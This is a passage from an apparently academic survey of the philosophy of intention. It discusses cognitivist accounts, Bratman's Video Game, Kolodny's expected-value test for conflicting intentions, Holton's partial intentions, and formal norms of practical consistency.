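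Ordinary speech gives the belief premise some support. Millgram recalls Harman's point that a man who says he has no worries about retirement because he plans to win the lottery must be joking. Elizabeth Anscombe observed that people naturally express an intention by saying "I am going to". Velleman says it would be paradoxical to add "but I don't believe that I will". Brunero answers that people do not always express intentions so confidently. A golfer facing a difficult putt would more naturally say that she is going to try to sink it, and she could add without paradox that she does not believe she will.

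The premise does not require certainty. Ruth can believe she will go to the sea while accepting that she may be wrong, just as she can believe a friend will be in town while accepting that the friend may have changed her plans.

### People who doubt that they will succeed

Bratman's absent-minded cyclist intends to stop at the bookstore without believing that he will. Bratman also describes a rescuer who intends to carry out a rescue but doubts that it will succeed. Brunero adds a man who intends to lift a heavy log off his porch but has no idea whether he will manage it. The cyclist doubts his memory, while the other two doubt that their efforts will be enough. If these people really have the intentions they seem to have, the belief premise is false. According to *Uncertainty and Intention*, Donald Davidson, Richard Holton and Kolodny have also argued against the premise.

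Harman suggested that people in such cases intend only to try. The rescuer intends to try to carry out the rescue, and he believes that he will try. This protects the belief premise, but Brunero argues that it fails to explain the incoherence that cognitivists wanted to explain. Suppose the log-lifter believes that he will lift the log only if he intends to bend his knees, but he does not intend to bend them. He is plainly incoherent. Yet he may remember that last time he kept his knees straight, tried to lift the log, and failed, so he does not believe that bending them is necessary for *trying*. If he intends only to try, he intends every means that he thinks necessary, and the proposal cannot explain his incoherence. Likewise, the cyclist may believe that he must intend to turn left on Bookstore Lane in order to reach the shop, but not in order to try to reach it.

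Velleman defends the premise in another way. He distinguishes plans, whose outcome the agent regards as settled, from goals, which the agent pursues without regarding the outcome as settled. He says that people use "intend" for both but that the belief premise holds only for plans. On this view, lifting the log is a goal. Brunero objects, much as before, that someone with the goal of lifting the log is incoherent if he will not intend the means he thinks necessary.

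Brunero's cases concern means and ends, but intention consistency faces a similar problem. Suppose that Ruth, on the beach, sees two swimmers in trouble in opposite directions. She intends to rescue each of them, knows that she cannot rescue both, and doubts that she can reach either. Her intentions seem inconsistent. But if she intends only to try, she believes that she will try to rescue each swimmer and that she cannot rescue both. These beliefs could all be true, so the cognitivist argument gives no grounds for criticizing her.

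Archer answers Brunero with a stricter account of trying, on which a person tries to do something only if she does everything that she believes is necessary and correctly believes is entirely up to her. A man who knows that his car will not start without the key, and who could easily insert it but does not, is not really trying to start the car. Likewise, the log-lifter must bend his knees to try to lift the log. If he knew last time that he had to bend them, and could have done so, he did not really try. If he did not know, he may have tried then, but now that he knows, he must bend them. An intention to try therefore commits him to intending the means.

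This account also helps with the two swimmers. To try in good faith to reach a swimmer, Ruth has to set off towards him, and she knows she cannot swim in both directions at once. She therefore cannot coherently believe that she will try to rescue both. The account does not help when a person can make both attempts with full effort, as in the Video Game.

The cyclist's case is harder for Archer to explain. In his view, something is entirely up to a person only if she is confident of overcoming every obstacle to it, including her own forgetfulness. The cyclist might forget any of the steps in getting to the bookstore, so he may believe that none of them is entirely up to him. Archer concludes that the cyclist can still count as intending to try, because he does not have to believe that he will do any particular thing. But then the account does not require him to intend to turn left on Bookstore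 Lane, which was Brunero's complaint.

Archer also compares "intend" with "insect". Biologists use "insect" more narrowly than other people, who sometimes apply it to spiders, and cognitivists can likewise restrict "intend" to cases where the agent believes she will act. This is a fair answer to anyone who appeals only to ordinary usage. But if people who doubt they will succeed must meet the same coherence requirements, a narrow definition leaves those requirements partly unexplained.

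### Does consistency need the belief premise?

Velleman also argues that without the belief premise, there would be no reason for a person's plans to be consistent. If someone intends to be in Chicago on Tuesday evening but has no belief about whether they will be there, Velleman sees no reason why they shouldn't also plan to have dinner near home.

Brunero replies that Velleman may be making a backup plan. If Velleman intends to eat near home only if he does not go to Chicago, his plans are consistent. People make backup plans even when they believe their first plan will succeed. For example, a golfer who expects to clear a pond may still carry a spare ball.

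If Velleman instead intends to eat near home whatever happens, his plans do conflict, but we can see that without the belief premise, as the case of the shopper at the market shows. Robert Audi holds that a person who intends to do something need only believe that she is more likely than not to do it. The farmer brings each fruit on four days out of five, so the shopper can meet this condition for each of her intentions. Her five beliefs about what is likely are also consistent with her belief that the farmer will bring only four fruits. Yet she still seems irrational if she intends to buy all five. But Brunero offers no explanation of his own, so he has not answered Velleman's question about why intentions need to be consistent.

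Velleman's remaining argument for cognitivism concerns coordination. When people coordinate around someone's intention, Velleman says, they assume that she will carry it out, and it would be odd for them to assume this if she were undecided about it herself. Brunero replies that people often don't assume this. When a basketball player intends to make a shot, a teammate may move into position for the rebound. If he assumed that the shot would go in, he would run back to defend instead. His planning also depends on what *he* believes about the shot, not on what the shooter believes. Bratman's planning theory can therefore explain how intentions help people coordinate without the belief premise.

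### Means and ends

If requirements on intention come from requirements on belief, cognitivists should be able to explain means-end coherence as well. Suppose again that Ruth intends to go to the sea but does not intend to book a ticket, though she believes she must. By the belief premise, she believes she will go. Rationality plausibly requires anyone who believes P, and believes that if P then Q, to believe Q or give up one of those beliefs. Ruth must therefore come to believe that she intends to book, stop believing that she will go, or stop believing that she must book.

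This falls short of means-end coherence, because Ruth might wrongly believe that she intends to book, in which case her beliefs would be coherent but her plans would not. As Millgram reports, Bratman objects to cognitivists that people sometimes misread their own intentions, and that this does not make an incoherent plan rational. Setiya tries to solve this problem by arguing that the mistaken belief would itself be irrational. Brunero doubts this, since people can be mistaken about themselves without being incoherent.

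Velleman thinks that means-end coherence also depends on the belief premise. He asks why rationality should oblige him to buy a ticket to Chicago if he may forget to take the trip. Brunero answers that it doesn't, because means-end coherence has wide scope, so Velleman can satisfy it by giving up the trip. Someone who was sure he would go could also give up the trip if he found that the fare was too high.

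Other cognitivists use a weaker premise. R. Jay Wallace holds that intending to do something involves believing only that it is possible. Brunero objects that someone can intend to go shopping without knowing whether the only shopping mall in town is open, and so without any belief about whether shopping is possible. He suggests an even weaker premise: a person who intends to do something does not believe that she *certainly will not* do it. This is enough to derive something close to means-end coherence:

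1. Ruth notices that she does not intend to book a ticket.
2. She believes that if she does not intend to book, she certainly will not go.
3. Rationality therefore requires her to conclude that she certainly will not go, or to give up one of these beliefs.
4. If she draws the conclusion, she no longer intends to go.
5. If she gives up the belief that she needs the ticket, or forms the intention to book and so no longer believes that she lacks it, she is also coherent again.

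This allows for the cyclist and the log-lifter, since neither is certain he will fail. But it does not cover someone who fails to notice that she lacks the intention to book. Brunero suggests that a cognitivist could excuse her, much as everyone excuses a person who does not know what means her end requires. He considers this the best cognitivist account of means-end coherence, but rejects it for two reasons.

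One problem is that the weaker belief premises do not explain why intentions must be consistent. Ruth can believe that each trip is possible, and not be certain that she will miss either one, while believing that she cannot make both. Audi's condition does better with directly contradictory intentions, since she cannot consistently believe that she is more likely than not to go to the sea and also more likely than not to stay away. But it does not account for the shopper's five intentions. Only the strong belief premise lets cognitivists fully explain intention consistency, and the cyclist and the log-lifter are counterexamples to that premise. Brunero adds that nobody has given a cognitivist explanation of enkrasia, and that a theory that explained all these requirements together would be preferable.

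His more serious objection is about how a person should restore coherence. When her beliefs clash, she should revise them according to the evidence. Ruth has strong evidence from introspection that she does not intend to book a ticket, and probably no evidence that she does. If she remains convinced that she needs one, she should conclude that she will not go to the sea, and so give up the trip. The same reasoning would apply to almost anyone who does not yet intend a necessary means, so cognitivism implies that such people should nearly always give up their ends. Yet it is often reasonable to keep the end and adopt the means.

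Some cognitivists think that an intention is a special kind of belief, which a person forms by deciding what to do and then makes true by acting. On that view, Ruth does not have to treat her lack of an intention to book as fixed evidence about her weekend, because she can decide to book, and her belief about what she will do changes with her decision. This is a good answer to the objection about evidence, but it makes intentions less like other beliefs. If snow is forecast in the mountains, Ruth can drop that trip because the day would be miserable, even though the prospect of a miserable day is not evidence about where she will be. These cognitivists still have to show that beliefs formed for such practical reasons must be consistent for the same reason as beliefs based on evidence.

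## Cases in which inconsistent intentions seem rational

Conflicting intentions would never be rational if they always got in the way of an agent's plans or always came with conflicting beliefs. In Bratman's Video Game, the player seems to have conflicting intentions that do neither. Bratman denies that the player has conflicting intentions, but critics of intention consistency think that the player does, and rationally so.

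### The Video Game

Bratman imagines playing a game in which he guides a missile towards a target. He is good at such games, but this one is hard and he doubts that he will succeed. He then takes on a second game of the same kind and, being ambidextrous, plays one with each hand. Finally, he learns that the games are linked so that he cannot hit both targets. There is a reward for hitting either. In the original version, the machines shut down if he is about to hit both targets at once. In a later version, the game ends as soon as he hits one. He aims at both because this gives him a better chance of hitting one.

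This seems a sensible way to play. The dispute is about what the player intends. If he intends to hit target 1, he must also intend to hit target 2, since he aims at both with the same effort, skill and doubt. He would then have two intentions that he knows he cannot both carry out, which intention consistency forbids.

Bratman originally used the case against what he calls the Simple View, on which anyone who does something intentionally intends to do it. Suppose the player hits target 1 in the way he was trying to. He hits it intentionally, so on the Simple View he intended to hit it, and by the same reasoning he also intended to hit target 2. Having both intentions would make him irrational. Since he isn't, Bratman concludes that he intended to hit neither target and that the Simple View is false.

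Critics of intention consistency hold instead that the player intends to hit each target and is not irrational, so rationality does not require consistent intentions. Hugh McCann gave an early argument of this kind in *Settled Objectives and Rational Constraints* (1991). In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman credits him with a challenge that Raz later developed. In *Requirements of intention in light of belief* (2019), Núñez thinks some of McCann's remarks suggest that practical rationality consists only in maximising expected utility, but he hesitates to attribute that view to McCann.

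### Letting the world decide

Kolodny gives similar examples in *The Myth of Practical Consistency* (2008). In one, an applicant would be happy at either of two state universities, knows that she cannot attend both, and doubts that either will take her. She can sensibly work hard on both applications and leave the outcome to the admissions offices. In another, Hidden Target, a target is behind one of two screens, and the player doesn't know which. He can fire at both, though he knows that at most one shot can hit it.

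On Saturday morning, Ruth must choose between the mountains and the sea, because the trains leave in opposite directions and nothing will settle the matter for her if she keeps both intentions. The player can instead "let the world decide," a phrase that Núñez (2020) takes from Bratman in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*. Sometimes a person can do this only for a while. The applicant, for example, would have to choose if both universities offered her a place.

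The difference depends partly on competition. Two intentions compete when adding the second lowers the chance that the first succeeds. The competition is total if the first then has no chance of succeeding, and partial if it still has some. Ruth's two trips compete totally, because boarding one train rules out the other trip.

In the Video Game, the two attempts compete only partially. Suppose the player has a 0.4 chance of hitting each target if he aims at it alone, and these chances are independent. If he aims at both, there is a 0.16 chance that both missiles are on course. If each missile is then equally likely to arrive first, his chance of hitting target 1 falls from 0.4 to 0.32. But he now has the same chance of hitting target 2, so his chance of hitting one or the other rises to 0.64.

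Competition between intentions is different from inconsistency. In Hidden Target, firing at the left screen need not make the shot at the right screen less likely to succeed, so the two intentions may be inconsistent without competing. Consistent intentions can also compete. If Ruth intends to walk in the mountains all Saturday and run a fast race on Sunday, she can do both, but the walk may slow her down in the race.

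### When two intentions are worth having

Kolodny gives a condition for when it is worth intending both of two incompatible things. Let

- S be how much better it is to succeed than not to try,
- F be how much worse it is to fail than not to try,
- Pm be the chance of success with the better of the two intentions alone, and
- Pb be the chance that one of them succeeds if the agent has both.

An agent with one intention gains S if she succeeds and loses F if she fails, so the expected value of having one intention is Pm × S − (1 − Pm) × F. If she has both intentions, at least one fails. She gains S and loses F if the other succeeds, and loses F twice if neither does. The expected value of having both is Pb × (S − F) − (1 − Pb) × 2F.

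Provided that Pb is greater than Pm, having both is at least as good as having one only if

S/F ≥ (1 − Pb + Pm) / (Pb − Pm).

If Pb is no greater than Pm, the second intention adds a failure without improving the chance of success, so no prize is large enough to justify it. Ruth is in this position. She cannot make progress towards both destinations, so intending both gives her no better chance of a good Saturday than intending one.

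For the player with independent chances of 0.4, Pm is 0.4 and Pb is 0.64. The threshold is 0.76/0.24, or about 3.17, so he should aim at both only if success is at least that many times as good as failure is bad.

| Value of success and cost of failure | Expected value of intending one hit | Expected value of intending both |
|---|---|---|
| S = 5, F = 1 | 1.4 | 1.84 |
| S = 2, F = 1 | 0.2 | −0.08 |

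Whether it is rational to aim at both targets also depends on the rules of the game. If the machines shut down whenever both missiles are on course, the player wins only if exactly one is, and Pb falls to 0.48. The threshold rises to 11.5, so he needs a far bigger prize to justify aiming at both. If the second missile costs nothing, as in Núñez's version, any improvement in his chance of winning is enough.

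These figures help explain why conflicting intentions are usually a bad idea. If Ruth keeps both trips in her plans, she and her friend will make arrangements for nothing, which makes failure worse. In the player's case, there are no such arrangements.

A defender of intention consistency can accept this arithmetic. It shows that the player does well to aim at both targets, but it doesn't show that aiming at a target involves intending to hit it.

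### Why contradictory beliefs fail the test

Kolodny thinks that two contradictory beliefs can never pass the same test. A belief succeeds if it is true and fails if it is false. Suppose Ruth has tossed a coin but not yet looked at it. If she believed both that it landed heads and that it did not, exactly one of her beliefs would be true, so Pb would be 1 and the threshold would be Pm/(1 − Pm). At least one of two contradictory claims has a probability of 0.5 or more, so the threshold can never be lower than 1.

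Ruth would pass the test only if she counted the gain from a true belief as at least as great as the loss from a false one. But then an even chance that the coin landed heads would be enough to justify her in believing that it did. A belief needs better support than that, so the loss from a false belief must be greater than the gain from a true one. Contradictory beliefs therefore always fail the test.

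Intentions have no similar limit, because the reward for hitting a target can be arbitrarily large compared with the penalty for missing. If Kolodny is right, the argument against contradictory beliefs does not apply to intentions. Cognitivists, who think intentions involve beliefs, would disagree, but they must then deny that the player intends to hit either target, since he doubts that he will hit either one.

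### Endeavouring without intending

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the book that followed his article, Bratman describes the player as endeavouring to hit each target. The player wants to hit it, and this desire guides his hand, but he does not intend to hit it. Endeavours need not be consistent, so he can endeavour to hit each target while knowing that he cannot hit both.

Bratman had already considered the reply that the player's good practical reasons to intend both hits override any presumption against conflicting intentions. He answers that the player needs only to try for each target. This may be true of most players, but Bratman allows that some people might have to intend each of two incompatible goals to pursue each as well as possible. If a player aimed badly whenever she tried to hit a target without intending to hit it, she would have a practical reason to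 intend both hits, and Bratman's answer would not apply to her.

Another reply is that intentions need to be consistent only when they concern the future. Bratman rejects this for two reasons. First, the player may have planned the game that morning as part of his day, and the intentions he formed then still have to fit with his other plans when he starts to play. Second, nobody thinks beliefs about the present are allowed to be less consistent than beliefs about the future.

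Núñez sets out three arguments that the player really does intend to hit each target:

1. He tries to hit each one, and trying to do something implies intending to do it.
2. He has the goal of hitting each one, and to have a settled goal just is to intend it.
3. If he hits a target, he does so intentionally, and doing something intentionally implies intending to do it.

The first premise is doubtful. Suppose a removal man strains to lift a piano solely to convince the owner that one person cannot lift it. He tries to lift it, but it would be strange to say that he intends to.

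Bratman argues against the third premise with the example of a runner who intends to finish a marathon and knows that doing so will wear down his trainers, which are a family heirloom. If he notices this as he runs, he wears them down intentionally. But he does not intend to wear them down, and he would not look for another way to do so if they held up. The example has nothing to do with consistency, so it gives defenders of intention consistency an independent reason to think that the player could hit a target intentionally without intending to hit it.

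The second argument is harder to answer, because the player pursues each target much as someone who intended to hit it would. He watches the missile and corrects its course as it drifts. Bratman answers that intentions also limit which other plans a person can adopt. Someone who intended outright to hit target 1 would treat hitting target 2 as ruled out. The player doesn't do this, and he doesn't make later plans that depend on hitting target 1 in particular.

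Bratman also says that if the player's attitudes towards the two targets do not make him irrationally inconsistent, those attitudes are not intentions to hit the targets. A critic can object that if this argument is sufficient, no example could count against the requirement. Bratman's appeal to how the player actually plans is stronger.

Even so, calling the player's attitude an endeavour does not explain what is wrong with Ruth. She might say that she only endeavours to reach the mountains and only endeavours to reach the sea. Intention consistency would then no longer apply, but she still would not know which train to board. For a sceptic such as Kolodny, the trouble is that her two projects compete totally, whatever her attitudes are called. Bratman can reply that she needs an intention because she has to settle where to go, and two endeavours do not settle that.

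### Intending something weaker

Bratman also considers that, instead of intending to hit each target, the player might intend to try to hit each one, to hit one of the two, or to hit each if he can. The player could carry out any of these intentions without hitting both targets.

The simplest proposal is that the player intends to hit one target or the other. This would fit a player who fires a single shot at two targets set close together, hoping to hit either. Bratman points out that the Video Game is different, because each target guides a separate attempt. The player adjusts one missile according to where target 1 is, and if he sees that he has hit it, he stops trying to hit it. An intention to hit one or the other is too vague to explain this on its own, but the player might combine it with intentions to guide each missile carefully. Hidden Target is easier to describe this way, since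 the player can intend to hit the target wherever it is, and fire at both screens as a means of doing so.

A case introduced by Richard Holton helps to compare these proposals. Archer's *Do We Need Partial Intentions?* retells it as follows. The library will suspend Richard's borrowing rights unless he returns or renews some overdue books by the end of the day. The best plan is to drop them off on the way home from a seminar, but he knows that he may ride straight past once he is on his bike. He could instead renew them online at home, where he keeps his password, but he would need his laptop, which he would otherwise leave at work. He packs both the books and the laptop.

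Archer thinks any account of the case must explain why Richard is not irrational for having both plans, though he cannot both return the books and renew them. It must also explain why, as long as he keeps both plans, it would be irrational of him to decide to leave either the books or the laptop behind. If he fully intends both to return and to renew the books, means-end coherence explains why he must pack for each, but he is irrational by the standard of intention consistency. If he intends only to return *or* renew them, he is consistent, but he doesn't have to pack either item in particular, since either plan would do.

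A defender of the "one or the other" proposal could answer that leaving the laptop behind would be imprudent rather than incoherent. Richard has good reason to want a second chance of avoiding suspension, and a requirement on intention does not have to explain why he should take it.

Richard might instead intend to return the books, and to renew them if he fails. Archer argues that the conditional intention adds nothing useful, because "if not returned, renewed" is logically equivalent to "returned or renewed", which returning the books already satisfies. On this reading, he doesn't need the laptop. But people don't usually understand backup plans this way. If Richard intends to renew the books should he forget to return them, and knows that he could then renew them only with his laptop, he has a reason to pack it now. The logical equivalence doesn't show otherwise, because the backup plan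 is for a situation in which the first plan has failed.

The Video Game is harder to treat as a plan with a backup, because the player guides both missiles at once. Perhaps he instead intends to hit each target if he can. This does not help if "can" means only that he has the ability, since he is able to hit either target and the condition therefore holds for both. A better proposal is that he intends to hit target 1 unless he hits target 2 first, and to hit target 2 unless he hits target 1 first. Bratman counts a conditional intention as realised when its condition does not hold, so the player would realise both intentions by hitting either target. However, players may not really have such elaborate intentions.

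Archer himself proposes that Richard intends to try to return the books and intends to try to renew them. He can make both attempts, so his intentions are consistent. Archer's strict account of trying, which he also uses to defend cognitivism, explains why Richard must pack for both. If Richard could easily pack the laptop but leaves it at work, he is not really trying to renew the books. The player can likewise try for each target with full effort. This is probably the best of these proposals, but it depends on rejecting Núñez's first argument, that anyone who tries to do something intends to do it.

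### Partial intentions

Holton instead thinks that Richard has two real but partial intentions, much as a person can have partial beliefs both that it will rain and that it won't. Someone who is 0.45 confident of rain and 0.55 confident of no rain isn't irrational. Holton suggests that partial intentions need be no more consistent than partial beliefs, so the ordinary consistency requirement would apply only to all-out intentions.

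As Archer reports it, Holton counts an intention as partial if and only if

1. it is designed to achieve some end, and
2. the agent has one or more alternative intentions designed to achieve the same end.

The player fits this definition, since he aims at each target in order to win. But Ruth's intentions may also be partial, if she intends to go to the mountains and intends to go to the sea, each as a way of getting out of town on Saturday. Holton would then have to excuse her, although someone like her is supposed to be open to criticism for violating intention consistency.

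In his later book, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Holton adds that the agent must not be irrational in having these attitudes. This condition excludes Ruth if she is irrational, but it makes the definition of partial intention depend on irrationality. Holton therefore cannot use the definition to explain why the player is rational and Ruth is not.

Archer objects that Holton has only described the kind of case that a theory of partial intention should explain. He also doubts the comparison with belief. Someone may be fairly confident that she will get a promotion without ever having considered that she will not. Her confidence implies some probability that she will not get it, but this does not give her a second state of mind. Richard, by contrast, has two plans and is preparing for both.

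Even if Holton can repair the definition, he has conceded a good deal to the critics by agreeing that someone can rationally have intentions of some kind that he knows he cannot all carry out. The remaining dispute is whether all-out intentions differ from these in more than name. A defender can say that they do, because other people can plan around an all-out intention. But if Richard tells a colleague that he may return the books today or may renew them, she cannot count on finding them on the shelf tomorrow.

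Not every apparent counterexample involves rival means to a single end. In *A preface paradox for intention*, Goldstein (2016) describes an agent who intends to do each of twenty things and also intends not to do all twenty. Goldstein considers her intentions rational, but agglomeration would require her to intend to do all twenty, which contradicts her intention not to. The twenty intentions need not be alternative ways of achieving anything, so Holton's definition need not apply to them.

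### High stakes and doubtful beliefs

In the Video Game, the player knows for certain that he cannot hit both targets. Núñez offers a different kind of counterexample, in which the agent believes something but would be foolish to plan on its being true.

His argument begins with the difference between believing something and being certain of it. Someone who is 90 per cent confident of a claim should not stake more than nine dollars on it to win one dollar. Planning on a belief is like betting on it, so sometimes the stakes are too high to plan on what one believes. Núñez believes that his blood type is O-positive, because doctors have told him so. If a student conducting a survey asks, he can say "O-positive". If a paramedic asks before giving him a transfusion, he should pay ten dollars for a test, although his belief has not changed.

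The same can happen with intentions. Núñez imagines that he believes his dog has rabies and intends to kill the dog if it does. He is waiting for the vet to confirm the diagnosis and, because he would hate to kill a healthy dog, doesn't yet intend to kill it. This breaches a requirement related to the four described earlier: if someone intends to do something on some condition, believes the condition holds, and believes he will not do it unless he intends to, he must intend to do it. Núñez is surely right to wait, so under strict liability the requirement as worded cannot be genuine.

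Núñez's case against intention consistency involves a doctor whose patient will die without a certain drug. Only a large dose could help. The doctor believes that such a dose is lethal, but she thinks there is a very slight chance that it will save the patient. Nothing else counts against giving it. So she intends to save the patient and intends to give the dose, while believing that the dose will kill him. Núñez also describes a fisherman who believes that a storm will catch him before he reaches the shore, but intends to reach it because doing so is his only chance of survival. If he does intend this, he violates intention-belief consistency.

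Núñez argues that the fisherman intends to get back, and not only to try, because he does everything that philosophers expect of someone who intends a thing. He treats reaching the shore as settled, starts the motor, and rules out staying to catch more fish. This argument is convincing for the fisherman but less so for the doctor. Philosophers also expect someone who intends an end to rule out whatever she believes would defeat it, and the doctor gives a dose that she believes will defeat hers. Núñez could answer that she rules out only what conflicts with the possibilities she is planning on, and that she is planning on the slight chance that the drug works.

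Others would deny that these people have the beliefs that Núñez attributes to them. According to Núñez, Brian Weatherson and Dorit Ganson hold that a person believes something only if she is confident enough to rely on it in the decision she faces. When the stakes rise, she may lose the belief without becoming less confident. On this view, the dog's owner no longer believes that the dog has rabies, though he still thinks it very likely, and he violates no rational requirement by waiting.

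Núñez objects that this makes belief depend on the wrong things. Suppose someone is equally sure that she has a head and that she has hands, and a stranger offers her a bad enough bet on whether she has a head. On this view, she would stop believing that she has a head but go on believing that she has hands, though her evidence for both has not changed. This is a real problem for the view, but the doctor's case has a problem too. It would be odd for the doctor to say, "This dose will kill him, and I am giving it to save him." She would more naturally say that it will *probably* kill him, and that belief is consistent with both her intentions.

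Núñez acknowledges that a reader who is sure of the requirements could use his cases to reject his view of belief. He thinks a consistency requirement should apply to the possibilities that an agent takes seriously in planning, which her beliefs do not always determine. He does not conclude that intentions may conflict freely. His cases are also compatible with a rule against intending what one is certain one will not do. The objection about missing beliefs does not apply to the Video Game, because the player knows that he cannot hit both targets and relies on this when he decides how to play.

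## Revised norms for conflicting intentions

The player in the Video Game aims at two targets and knows that he can hit only one. If he is rational and intends both hits, intention consistency is wrong as worded. A better-worded norm might still explain what is wrong with Ruth's two plans for Saturday. There are two main proposals for such a norm. Hein Duijf, Jan Broersen and John-Jules Meyer hold that some single action should be best for all of an agent's intentions. Núñez suggests that an agent should not have an intention if she believes that having it would defeat something else she intends.

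### A single best action

Duijf, Broersen and Meyer start from Bratman's defence of consistency, which is that people with inconsistent intentions cannot use them to coordinate what they do. They take this to mean that an agent should always have an available action that is faithful to each of her intentions. They accept a norm if following it guarantees that she has such an action, but they also ask whether the norm is stricter than it needs to be. The second question is needed because a rule against having more than one intention at a time would pass the first test, and that is not a plausible requirement of rationality.

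Their model covers one choice at one moment.

- W is the set of possible worlds, meaning all the ways things could still turn out.
- An action K is the set of worlds that remain possible if the agent performs it. If she closes a door, only worlds with the door closed remain. The available actions do not overlap, and together they cover W.
- An intention J is the set of worlds in which what the agent intends comes about.

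An action K′ is at least as good as K for J if K′ guarantees J or K cannot lead to J (K′ ⊆ J or K ∩ J = ∅). K′ is better than K if, in addition, K is not at least as good as K′. An action is optimal for J if no available action is better.

Suppose someone intends to get five dollars and can take five dollars from a table, gamble for five dollars, or leave with nothing. Taking the money is better than gambling, and gambling is better than leaving. In general, if some action guarantees what the agent intends, only actions that guarantee it are optimal. If none does, every action that might achieve it is optimal, however small the chance.

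An agent's intentions are *practically consistent* if at least one available action is optimal for all of them. Duijf, Broersen and Meyer also accept a rule against knowingly intending the impossible. They need this rule because every action is equally useless for an impossible end, so every action counts as optimal for it.

### Ann and Britney

Ann is in a grocery shop with one dollar. She can afford broccoli or cauliflower but not both. The shopkeeper offers her a gamble in which she pays her dollar and gets either both vegetables or nothing. Ann intends to get broccoli, intends to get cauliflower, and intends to get both.

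| Action | Broccoli | Cauliflower | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy broccoli | Certain | Impossible | Impossible |
| Buy cauliflower | Impossible | Certain | Impossible |
| Gamble | Possible | Possible | Possible |

All three intentions are fulfilled if she wins the gamble, so they are consistent. She also satisfies agglomeration, the demand that separate intentions combine into one, because she already intends to get both vegetables. But buying broccoli is the only optimal action for the first intention, buying cauliflower is the only one for the second, and gambling is the only one for the third. Whatever she does, she fails to take the best action for at least two of her intentions.

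Britney is in a cookie shop where she can gamble for a prize. If she gambles, she is certain to win either a doughnut or a cookie, but not both. If she does not, she gets neither. She intends to get a doughnut and also intends to get a cookie. She cannot fulfil both intentions, but gambling is the only action that might fulfil either, so it is optimal for both, and she has no difficulty deciding what to do.

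Duijf, Broersen and Meyer draw four results from the model:

1. Ordinary consistency is not enough to ensure that an agent has an action faithful to all her intentions. Ann's case shows this whether consistency means that each pair of intentions can come true together, that all of them can, or that the agent also has one intention covering them all.
2. Practical consistency is both necessary and sufficient for having such an action.
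3. Ordinary consistency is not necessary for it, as Britney's case shows.
4. If each intention is possible and concerns only the agent's own actions, her intentions are practically consistent if and only if they can all come true together.

They admit that the second result is formally trivial. It follows directly from their definition of a faithful action as an optimal one, so its value depends on whether that definition captures what intentions are for.

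The fourth result is that, when an agent's intentions concern only her own actions, they can all come true together exactly when some action is optimal for all of them. An intention concerns only her own actions if she fulfils it exactly when she performs one of a certain set of actions. Each available action then either guarantees the intention or rules it out, and the optimal actions are the ones that guarantee it. If all her intentions come true together in some world, the action that leads to that world must guarantee each of them, so it is optimal for all. Conversely, an action that is optimal for all her intentions guarantees them all, so they can all come true together. Ordinary consistency is therefore enough when Ruth intends to board one train and intends to board another. The two norms differ only when an intention depends partly on luck or on other people.

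### Can one intend to win a gamble?

Someone might say that Britney intends only to gamble and merely hopes for a doughnut. If people can intend only their own actions, she could not intend to win one, and the fourth result implies that practical consistency would add nothing to the ordinary requirement.

Bratman cannot easily avoid the problem this way. His theory of shared activity relies on intentions that *we* do something, which include other people's actions, and he holds that the same norms apply to these and to intentions to act alone. Duijf, Broersen and Meyer conclude that he should adopt their norm.

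There are also independent reasons to reject the restriction. Núñez (2019), in *Intending Recalcitrant Social Ends*, describes a general who orders his troops in the morning to march south the next day. He is sure they will obey, so by the afternoon he no longer intends to do anything to bring the march about. But if a lieutenant asked whether he intended the troops to march south, he would say yes. It would also be irrational for him to decide to cut their provisions if he believed this would prevent the march.

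People can apparently also intend things that they do not expect to achieve. Núñez may intend to beat a much better chess player because winning would mean a great deal to him. He treats winning as his settled goal, watches how the game is going and looks for moves that would help. But Núñez thinks that people cannot intend something, such as a sunny day, if they believe they cannot affect its chances. Britney can affect her chances of getting a doughnut, since she has none unless she gambles.

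But on Núñez's account, someone who intends an end also rules out other ends that she believes are inconsistent with it. Britney does not rule out getting a cookie, although getting one would mean getting no doughnut. Bratman makes the same point about the player in the Video Game, but it is stronger in Britney's case because the player steers each missile separately, whereas Britney does only one thing, which she would also do if she simply intended to win a doughnut or a cookie.

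Duijf, Broersen and Meyer reply that someone with only the intention "doughnut or cookie" would also be rational, but that Britney is already practically consistent with her two intentions. This is true if she has two intentions, but the critic doubts that she does.

Ann's case depends less on intending to win a gamble. Suppose she drops the intention to get both vegetables but keeps her separate intentions to get each one. She can guarantee either vegetable by buying it, and the two intentions could still come true together, but they call for different purchases. This shows that intentions which can come true together may be practically inconsistent. It doesn't show that agglomeration is too weak, because Ann no longer intends to get both. If nobody can intend to win a gamble, she cannot form that intention, and a defender of agglomeration can criticise her for that reason.

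### How firmly an intention commits

The model also assumes that every intention commits the agent unconditionally, so she is not allowed to weigh one against another and settle for a compromise. Bratman does describe intentions as controlling conduct and filtering out options that do not fit with them, but the claim that they filter out every option except the best goes further.

Suppose that, in Bratman's example of the flight home, the cab were certain to get him to the airport in time and the bus very nearly certain. On the model, his intention to fly would exclude the bus, even if the cab cost ten times as much. That seems wrong, because deciding to catch the flight does not commit him to paying any price to raise his chance of catching it by a fraction of a per cent.

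The logician Olivier Roy proposes a milder reading of the filter, on which an intention excludes only options incompatible with fulfilling it. On this reading, Ann can gamble, since the gamble might fulfil each of her intentions. More generally, if all of an agent's intentions can come true together, some action might make them all come true, and that action is compatible with each of them. Overall consistency would then always leave the agent an admissible action, so the first result would fail for that version of the requirement. Britney's case would be unaffected, because gambling is compatible with each of her intentions even though they cannot both come true.

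Holton would question whether the commitment is unconditional in Britney's case too. If she wants either prize as a way of having something sweet, her intentions are partial intentions as *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* defines them, and partial intentions have to meet weaker consistency requirements.

### Which decision rule?

The comparison of actions comes from a principle that the statistician Leonard Savage thought almost everyone accepts, which is roughly to prefer an action that is sure to do at least as well. It ignores probabilities. Duijf, Broersen and Meyer say that other decision rules would serve their argument as long as

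1. an agent who can guarantee what she intends must do so, and
2. an agent with only one action that might fulfil her intention must perform it.

The first assumption gives the result about Ann, and the second gives the result about Britney. Someone who prefers expected utility can therefore restate the norm by scoring each intention 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The norm then requires that some single action maximize the expected score of every intention, which means giving each one its best possible chance of success.

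The verdict on Ann and Britney stays the same, but the verdict on other cases changes. In the Video Game, no action guarantees a hit. Aiming at both targets might hit either one, so it is optimal for both intentions by the original rule. But when the two attempts compete, the player is more likely to hit a given target if he aims at it alone, so by the probability rule the best action for each intention is to aim only at its target. His intentions are therefore practically inconsistent by this rule, even though aiming at both targets is the best way to win.

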